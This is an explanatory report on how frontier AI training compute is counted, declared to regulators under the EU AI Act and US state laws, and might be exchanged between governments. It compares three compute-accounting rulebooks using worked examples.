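# International Reporting of Frontier AI Training Compute and the Selective Adoption of Reporting Standards

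## What is a training-compute declaration, and why would governments exchange them?

A training-compute declaration is a formal report in which an AI developer or a state discloses how much computation it used to train a model or how much computing hardware it owns. Several laws impose extra duties on AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them, so some developers already have to calculate this amount and report it to a regulator. It remains an open question whether governments could collect these figures on a common form and share them with each other.

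An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. In a training run, computers repeatedly expose the model to data and adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. This takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week when running at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

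A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reporting above 10^26 FLOP. One A100 running at its full rated speed would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the American one.

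### How large the thresholds are in chips, months and money

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and training, estimates that the company xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train its Grok 4 model. An H100-hour is one hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI puts the run's total compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run it knows of. That is roughly 49 million H100-hours for every 10^26 FLOP, and the rest of the table is calculated from this rate.

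| Training compute | H100-hours | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rent at $2.00 an hour | Rent at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.9 million | 3 weeks | 2 days | $10 million | $12 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 49 million | 7 months | 3 weeks | $98 million | $116 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 246 million | 2.8 years | 3.4 months | $490 million | $580 million |

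The lower price is within the range of $1.90 to $2.20 that Epoch AI used for its $490 million estimate for Grok 4. Rents have risen since. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%, and the higher price comes from an item on an investors' news feed, *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*. About $115 million is therefore a fair current figure for 10^26 FLOP, but the margin of error is large because Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on public statements by xAI that it describes as often vague. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the cost at $70 million, assuming a rent of $1.80 that they considered rather optimistic.

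These sums cover only the final training run. Experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The thresholds are also low relative to what leading developers now spend. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a 10^26 run would cost about 1% of that. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

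### What a declaration contains

A basic declaration states who trained what, where, when, and with how much compute. For example, it might state that company A trained model M at data centre B between March and June, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The company's name identifies who a regulator can fine. The place and dates let a reader compare the total with the hardware. If data centre B held only 10,000 H100s, the declaration would be wrong, because those chips would have needed well over a year to do that much computation.

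Executive Order 14110 called for two kinds of report, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes in detail. Developers had to report training runs above the threshold, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, so their reports covered the compute available for use rather than the compute used. The order also called for compute providers, which rent out chips in their data centres, to tell the Department of Commerce when a foreign customer trained a model above the threshold.

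The timing of declarations can also vary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not commit the UN, describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run begins. The compute provider would check for this notice before making the chips available.

Without declarations, outsiders have to estimate training compute, and their estimates are not very good. Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found 33, on a list that runs to mid-2025. It marks only one total, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not tell whether another 22 models were above the threshold. A regulator that relied on public information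 would therefore be unsure about a large share of the models its law covers.

### Why regulators chose compute

Proposals for reporting large training runs came before the laws. In a submission to a British government review, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) proposed that companies report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps beginning with a voluntary pilot. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for such reporting.

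Much of the argument for declaring training compute is about timing. A model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, but its training compute can be estimated in advance from its design and the amount of data. Developers make this estimate because they need a budget before committing tens of thousands of chips. A regulator that knows the figure early can insist on strong security during the training run, when a thief could already copy the model.

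Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, though deciding which operations to count is harder, and the rulebooks differ on this. Heim and Koessler think compute is difficult to game because, although a developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular test, cutting compute without changing methods will generally produce a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high enough threshold won't cover university groups and small firms.

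Compute providers could serve as an outside check on declarations, because they already meter their customers for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues judge that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish training from the everyday running of a finished model, and measure how much compute the job used. The check would be partial, because without access to the customer's code and data the provider could not tell which data went into the model or whether the developer had run a given safety test. It also depends on the provider's independence from the developer. Google trains on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have had close financial ties to the developers they supply, which gives provider and developer a reason to agree on a false report.

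Hardware has some physical advantages over other things a government might count. A hundred thousand chips and their power supply, for example, cannot be emailed abroad as an algorithm can. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarising a 2024 report on computing power and AI governance, lists four advantages of large-scale compute: it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it), quantifiable, and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

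Compute declarations matter only if compute is connected with danger. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute goes with lower loss (a measure of a model's error on its data), that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk. They concede that every link is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They therefore want regulators to use a compute threshold only as a first filter for deciding where to look, much as the EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with 45 million monthly users for closer scrutiny. Researchers now dispute whether compute is still good enough to serve as that first filter.

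### The case for sending the figures abroad

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued for reporting between countries as well as within them. He said an international reporting regime "would enable detection of attempts to avoid domestic regulation". The Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) gives his example of a developer that spreads one training run over several compute providers in several countries.

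Suppose a training run takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer divides it equally among providers in three countries, each of which requires reports above 10^26. Each provider handles 8 × 10^25 FLOP and correctly reports nothing. The full run becomes visible only if someone adds the three parts together. To make that possible, the countries would have to collect figures below the threshold as well as above it, identify the customer in the same way, and count operations by the same rule. This is the argument for adopting a common form as well as agreeing to stay in touch.

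A developer's duty to report normally covers the whole run, wherever the chips are, so an honest developer would declare 2.4 × 10^26 and the split would hide nothing. Exchange between governments is useful when a developer under-reports or answers to no regulator. The initiative's account of the talk names no developer that has tried to hide compute by splitting a run, though Heim, Fist and colleagues also take the possibility seriously enough to propose that providers share information about it in a privacy-preserving form.

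A more ordinary worry is that if one country requires reporting on its own, developers and providers will have a reason to move their business to a country that does not. A developer can also rent chips abroad without moving. A government could make domestic providers report on all their foreign customers, but this would conflict with other countries' privacy law. The EU's top court has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest that an American provider with a customer in an allied country should report to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government in return. This would be a small-scale exchange of declarations between governments, and it seems to be the most realistic starting point anyone has proposed.

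In a more ambitious proposal, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) would extend standards, licensing and liability to the global level, with an international body that certifies whole jurisdictions. That body would presumably want comparable figures from each jurisdiction. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that if governments had a trusted common source of information about each other's AI capacity, they would be less likely to overestimate their rivals' capacity and race against them.

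### Why a government might refuse

Trager himself raised two difficulties in Seoul. Providers' customers expect confidentiality, so he proposed reporting only metadata (data about the job, without its contents) wherever possible. He also thought states' national-security concerns might require some exceptions to reporting.

The exceptions are the weaker of his two answers, because a government would be most likely to invoke them for military and intelligence work, which is what its rivals most want to know about. An exchange with a broad security exception could still expose a company evading its regulator, but it would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

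Declarations can reveal trade secrets, though this concern is easy to overstate. An official figure for a released model gives a competitor only modest help, because outsiders can often already estimate the training total to within a factor of two or three. A notice filed before training reveals far more, because it discloses the size and date of an investment that the market does not yet know about. Site-level reports are even more sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information, and a map of a country's largest data centres would help anyone who wanted to sabotage them.

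The underlying problem is distrust of what the receiving government would do with the data. Heim, Fist and colleagues give one example from China and one from the United States. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request. In 2022 the US government used its foreign-surveillance powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A firm in either country might reasonably doubt that a compute report would stay with the AI regulator.

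### Annexes, protocols, standards and codes

Governments that wanted to exchange declarations could choose among several legal forms, which differ mainly in who has to agree and what happens to a party that does not agree.

| Form | What it is | Whom it binds | How a party stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty annex | An attachment to a treaty, usually for technical detail such as definitions and forms | Every state that joins the treaty, unless the treaty makes the annex optional | It declines the treaty, or opts out of the annex where the treaty allows this |
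| Protocol | A separate agreement under a parent treaty | Only the states that join the protocol itself | It joins the parent treaty and leaves the protocol alone |
| Technical standard | A published specification from a standards body, for instance a method for counting FLOP | Nobody, until a law or contract requires its use | It uses another method |
| Voluntary code | A set of commitments that firms or states sign | Its signatories, politically more than legally | It does not sign, or signs only some parts |

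The forms can be combined. A treaty might contain the promise to exchange figures, an annex might contain the declaration template, and a technical standard might set the counting rule that the annex refers to.

All of these regimes leave room for selective adoption, accepting some modules of a regime and declining others. A module is any part that a party can accept separately, such as the counting rule, a register of chips, or inspections. If a state adopts the common counting rule and refuses the chip register, its declared totals will be comparable with those of other states, but nobody abroad will be able to tell whether its chips did much more computation than it declared.

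### Whether any agreement already requires this

As of late November 2026, no agreement in force is known to oblige states to exchange training-compute figures. One could still exist. Ruling that out would require a close reading of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the various G7, OECD and UN processes. The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act is different because companies owe it to the European Commission.

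Treaties with compute thresholds have been proposed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds one of its own.

The United States and China, the two rivals whose exchange would matter most, have agreed to much less. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI. Their parallel statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*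 (2026). None of these accounts mentions compute figures. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen later that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. At the meeting, Trump also restated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

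## How is training compute counted, and why do the rulebooks disagree?

Governments can compare declared totals only if developers calculate them in the same way, and nothing yet requires this. Three published rulebooks explain how to count training compute. For the same model, they can produce totals that differ by a factor of three, even if the developer is honest and keeps perfect records. Nearly all of that gap comes from decisions about which work belongs to a model, such as whether to include the compute used for a larger model that it learned from, rather than from the arithmetic, which fits on one line.

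### Two formulas

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two methods. A developer may pick either, or use another method that is accurate enough. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. Utilisation matters because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% in practice. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 57%, near the top of that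 range.

One of the Commission's worked examples is an image generator that took 200,000 hours of A100 time to train. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

The second method starts from the model's design:

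C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from adding the two parts of a training step. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

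This shortcut suits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a draft by the Commission department that oversees these rules, therefore defined P as the number of active parameters. The final text defines P as the total number and limits the formula to "some dense" models. Applying the final formula to a mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many total as active parameters would overstate the compute tenfold.

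The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the texts a model processes. To keep this omission negligible, the Commission restricts the shortcut to "large" models, defined as those with significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens they can process at once. As written, this excludes almost no models. For a model that processes a million tokens at a time, the threshold would be about 83,000 parameters, and the smallest language model in the annex has 600 million. The Commission probably meant the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than its parameter count.

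### A published model, worked both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues use the second formula to calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the 5% or so of training that used very long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's result is about 6% too low.

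Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so their combined peak is 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Large runs usually last two to four months, so the first formula gives the following totals for this cluster.

| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
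| 120 days | 3.4 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

At 40% utilisation, the cluster would reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 68 days, so the two methods are compatible. But the values in the table span a factor of six, and an outsider who knows only the number of chips can't narrow that range much without the logs Meta has.

When developers disclose enough for both calculations, the results are usually closer than this. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), though elsewhere in the study they recommend the harmonic mean. For two estimates that differ by 1.4 times, the choice of mean changes the answer by only 1% to 2%.

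Some gaps are much larger, and one of the European Commission's own examples seems to contain one. In it, a language model with one billion parameters used 370,000 H100-hours, which the hardware formula converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The Commission did not apply the other formula to this model, but reaching the same total that way would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the annex. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or they were mostly used for something other than ordinary training steps, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from.

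The main practical difference between the methods is that a hardware estimate counts everything the chips did, with no easy way to tell afterwards which operations were used for what. A design-based estimate can assign each operation to a stage of training, but it covers only the stages the developer thought to include. A hardware estimate also fails for work done on someone else's chips, such as when a developer pays to query another company's model. For regulators, Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method because it is simple and reveals less about the model's design. However, all three rulebooks exclude particular techniques, and Erben and colleagues add that the hardware method works well only if the rules exclude none.

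### Three rulebooks side by side

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, but they set out the interpretation that the Commission uses in enforcement. The comparison here uses the text of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which may be an error for 2025 or may refer to a revision.

*Measuring Training Compute* (2024) is a short brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers seven principles meant to leave developers less room to game the count. The three researchers are from MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and did not write with any particular law in mind.

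| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training data that a model generated) | Count the generation, unless the data are public | Silent | Count, unless the data were already openly available |
| Discarded samples of synthetic data | Count those generated to obtain the samples used | Silent | Count |
| Discarded training branches | No explicit rule | Exclude | Count |
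| Teacher models used in distillation | Exclude the teacher's training | Silent | Count, unless the teacher was already openly available |
| Recomputation to save memory | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Silent |
| Safety work | Exclude testing, count training that changes the model | Leave out separately trained safety filters, otherwise silent | Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society |
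| Permitted error | 30% of the reported figure | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Reasonable estimates, no figure |

Much of the disagreement is about what the total should measure. The Forum wants a proxy for the finished model's capability, so it leaves out operations that don't add to that capability. Casper and colleagues want to know how much compute the whole project used, because a developer can easily move work out of a narrower count. The Commission has less freedom than either, because a recital of the AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) among the activities that count.

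The Commission counts training compute in two ways, so a developer can give two correct totals for the same model under the same law. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which is indicative of whether a model is "general-purpose", developers include only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, subject to a list of exceptions.

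### Synthetic data

Under the European Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100, because it had to make 100 to find those 10. Counting them all can add a lot to the total. Generating a token takes one forward pass, about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten answers for each one it trains on, using the same model for both, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, so the simple formula would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

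AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go by having it play against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, the search that produced each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would include about 0.2% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would also count the self-play, because its value depended on the model's state at the time.

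They would, however, exclude the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data, which another developer could use just as well. They compare this data to text written by people, whose production nobody counts, and point out that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the recital in the AI Act suggests including this compute. The strongest point in their favour is that if the rules count only in-house generation, a company can lower its total by buying the same data from someone else.

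The Commission's rule closes that loophole in principle, because it covers all synthetic data that are not publicly accessible. But a buyer may not know how much computation the seller used or how many samples it discarded. The AI Office recognised this in its draft and allowed reasonable estimates, but the final text has only the general rule on estimation.

The exception for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish the datasets they generate, because doing so removes the compute used to generate them from the developer's total. Casper and colleagues noticed a similar loophole in their own exemption for open resources, and suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the six months before development began. They also propose a separate threshold for the cost of development, because compute is a poor guide to spending on data. Data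 written by people is expensive even though it uses no compute, while machine-generated data uses a lot of compute but is cheap.

### Teachers, branches and merged models

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually more capable model (the teacher). The student can become quite good with little training of its own. Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole in compute accounting. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its more powerful model R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

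They describe the Commission's draft as counting teacher models. That is their interpretation, because the AI Office's section on estimating compute mentions neither teachers nor distillation. It covers activities "directly feeding into the training", with synthetic data generation as the example. The European Commission settled the question in the final text by excluding the compute used to train a parent model. However, if the teacher generates private training data, the compute used to run the teacher still seems to count under the rule on synthetic data.

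A reasonable argument for leaving out the teacher's compute is that one teacher may serve twenty students, and adding its whole training to each student's total would count the same FLOP twenty times. Erben and colleagues add that nobody knows how to calculate what share of a teacher's training ended up in the student. But leaving the teacher out entirely understates the compute behind a distilled model, which matters most when the developer never releases the teacher and so may never declare it anywhere.

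Developers often train several versions of a model and discard most of them, which raises a similar question about whether to count the discarded branches. The Frontier Model Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, treating such experiments as general research. The Commission has no specific rule on discarded branches, but it excludes computation that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, which would cover most of them. Casper and colleagues object that these exclusions let a developer leave a substantial part of its work uncounted. The boundary is hard to enforce either way. If a developer trains five versions and releases the best, the other four arguably contributed to the result, much like the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's own example.

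The rules also differ when a developer combines finished models. Suppose a developer builds one mixture-of-experts model from the parameters of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule counts the training of all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP, although they concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The Forum would count all ten if the developer then trained the combined model further. If the ten models only worked side by side, the Forum would treat them as ten separate models.

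### Recomputation and precision

During training, a computer stores the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, developers often delete some of these results and recalculate them later. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude this repeated calculation because it doesn't improve the model. Casper and colleagues count it, along with multiplications by zero, because the hardware performs these operations.

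The exclusion is easy to apply with the 6PD formula, which never included the repeated work. With the hardware formula, the result depends on how the developer measures utilisation (U). The repeated work is left out if U covers only the useful operations, but included if U covers everything the chips did. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP to the usual six per parameter per token, so including it raises the total by a third. The Commission's annex defines U only as the average percentage of utilisation, which allows either measurement.

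The rules on precision look settled. Chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, typically 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of the length roughly doubles the speed. The Forum and the Commission count every operation equally, however long the numbers are. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of FLOP perform almost equally well at 32 and 16 bits.

H, the peak speed, is hard to choose. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run declares about half the true total. Many runs use both formats. The AI Office had told developers to use a weighted average when the same chips worked in different formats, but the averaging rule in the final text mentions only different types of hardware.

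### Safety work

Casper and colleagues propose stricter rules than the other rulebooks on almost everything except safety work. They would exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from the training data, training the model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for national-security risks. They don't want a compute threshold to discourage such work. To prevent abuse, a developer would have to justify each exemption in writing, and an auditor could check the justification.

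Erben and colleagues advise against exemptions of this kind. They argue that safety and capability are hard to separate, and that a technique meant for one often improves the other. The European Commission's rule falls in between. It counts compute used to train the model to refuse requests, because that training changes the model's parameters, but not compute used for evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which leave the model unchanged.

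The dispute probably matters more as a question of principle than for its effect on the FLOP count. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute, and training it to refuse requests would be only part of that. They also estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went to post-training, so fine-tuning as a whole is no longer always a small share. But most of R1's post-training was to improve reasoning, which nobody proposes to exempt.

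### What 5% and 30% mean

In the table, the Frontier Model Forum's 5% error margin applies to shortcuts, such as ignoring operations that barely affect the total, while the European Commission's 30% applies to the whole estimate, including everything the developer doesn't know. The AI Office had used the 5% rule for approximations in its draft. The Commission says it chose the wider margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training is complete.

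For Llama 3.1 405B, the standard formula differs from the detailed figure by about 6%, so on a strict reading of the 5% limit the Forum would not accept it for that model. But the Forum also accepts a much cruder method, which multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed without adjusting for utilisation. At 40% utilisation, that gives two and a half times the true total. The Forum suggests this method mainly for a first look at which models might be near a threshold, where an overestimate does no harm, but it would be badly misleading in a declaration.

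The Commission allows a generous error margin of 30% of the reported estimate, so a report of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^26. Two developers with identical runs of 10^26 FLOP could therefore report 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 and both comply, provided each gave its best judgement. The guidelines also ask for two significant figures, which is more precise than such an estimate warrants.

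Erben and colleagues tolerate errors of this size because thresholds rise by factors of ten. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together account for less than 20% of total compute. This is sensible for a model far from any threshold, but the margin of error can determine whether a model near a threshold counts as above or below it.

### One invented model, three totals

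A hypothetical developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, which adds 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning takes 2 × 10^25, and generating private synthetic data takes 3 × 10^25. The developer also uses 1 × 10^25 on a branch it abandons, and it uses its own teacher model, which took 6 × 10^25 to train.

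| Component (in units of 10^25 FLOP) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic data | 0 (silent) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Discarded branch | 0 | 0 (on a reading) | 1.0 |
| Training of the teacher | 0 (silent) | 0 | 6.0 |
| Recomputation | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **5.6** | **8.6** | **16.8** |

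All three totals are well above the European threshold of 10^25, so the choice of rulebook doesn't affect whether the model crosses it. Only the total under Casper and colleagues' principles, 1.68 × 10^26, is above 10^26, the other threshold that lawmakers have used. The teacher accounts for most of the difference between that total and the Commission's. If the developer had downloaded an existing open model as the teacher, the total would fall to 1.08 × 10^26, still just above the threshold. The calculation also assumes that none of the fine-tuning was purely for safety.

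The Forum's total is the least certain because its brief doesn't mention synthetic data. The table counts zero for synthetic data, which assumes that the Forum means only the computation that trains the model itself. But the Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model contains no explicit information from them, and synthetic data do feed information into the final model, so one could argue that the computation used to generate them should count. The total would then be 8.6 × 10^25, the same as the Commission's. The zero for the teacher is more certain, since the Forum treats separately trained systems as separate models.

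The Commission's figure of 8.6 × 10^25 leaves out the discarded branch because it treats the branch as research. Counting the branch would raise the total to 9.6 × 10^25. Even without it, the 30% margin runs from 6.0 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 could not tell from the declaration alone whether the model had crossed it. The developer could also lower the total to 5.6 × 10^25 by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

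The chips actually performed 1.68 × 10^26 FLOP, including the teacher's. Someone who checked the developer's data centres would therefore find three times as much compute as the Forum's total and twice as much as the Commission's, even if the developer had reported nothing false. To explain the difference, the developer would have to break the total down, which Casper and colleagues propose making a duty. For each activity, the developer would describe what it did and why, give the calculation and the resulting compute, and justify any estimate or exemption. A reader who prefers another rulebook could then recalculate the total. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this breakdown would give regulators more sensitive information to protect than a single number would.

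## Who must declare training compute today, and to whom?

Among the laws that use a compute threshold, only the EU's AI Act clearly requires developers to report total training compute. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but the safety documents they require need not include a FLOP figure. The United States nearly had a national reporting rule in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order behind it before the rule was final.

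| Law | Threshold | In force | Who receives the filings | Must the developer report the figure? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
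| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | $1 million per violation, possibly $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Not unless the agency adds it to its form | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | No | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

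### The European notice

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP or of it becoming known that the model will do so. The Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to this duty from the Digital Omnibus, this year's package of amendments to the AI Act. Article 51 sets the threshold, which the Commission can change by delegated act, without the full legislative process. No such act is known as of late November 2026.

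The notice should usually arrive early, because the European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notice period starts then. A developer that decides in early March to begin a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in May would have to file before the end of March. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the compute it actually uses, even after release. If it releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds the threshold and the developer must notify the Commission.

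The notice must give the total and describe how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. Developers often file it before training, so the total is often a forecast. Article 52 doesn't require a second notice if the run grows. A developer that notified 2.0 × 10^25 and finished at 6.0 × 10^25 would have to update its technical documentation, which the European Commission's question-and-answer page describes as covering computational resources and energy consumption. But the AI Office receives that documentation only on request. The Commission could therefore hold planned totals that nobody has corrected, and any totals it shared abroad could be wrong for the same reason.

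A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It may submit actual or forecast test results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. The developer's extra duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

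This argument should get easier for models just above 10^25. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Now that leading models exceed 10^26, a model at 1.5 × 10^25 is probably no longer close to the most advanced. Its developer would still have to report the figure to make the argument, so the threshold could continue to trigger reporting after it stops being a good test of risk.

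The duty can also fall on a company that modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

A larger gap exists for models that stay inside the company. The AI Act applies to firms that place a model on the EU market, including through an online interface or as part of a product. The Commission also counts internal use if it is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that keeps a model for its own research, or withholds it from Europe, could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to notify at all.

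### Who sees the European figure

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it sets no deadline for the first list and lets the Commission protect trade secrets. It is unclear whether a list has appeared. The list need only name the models. A reader could guess that a listed model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate models for other reasons.

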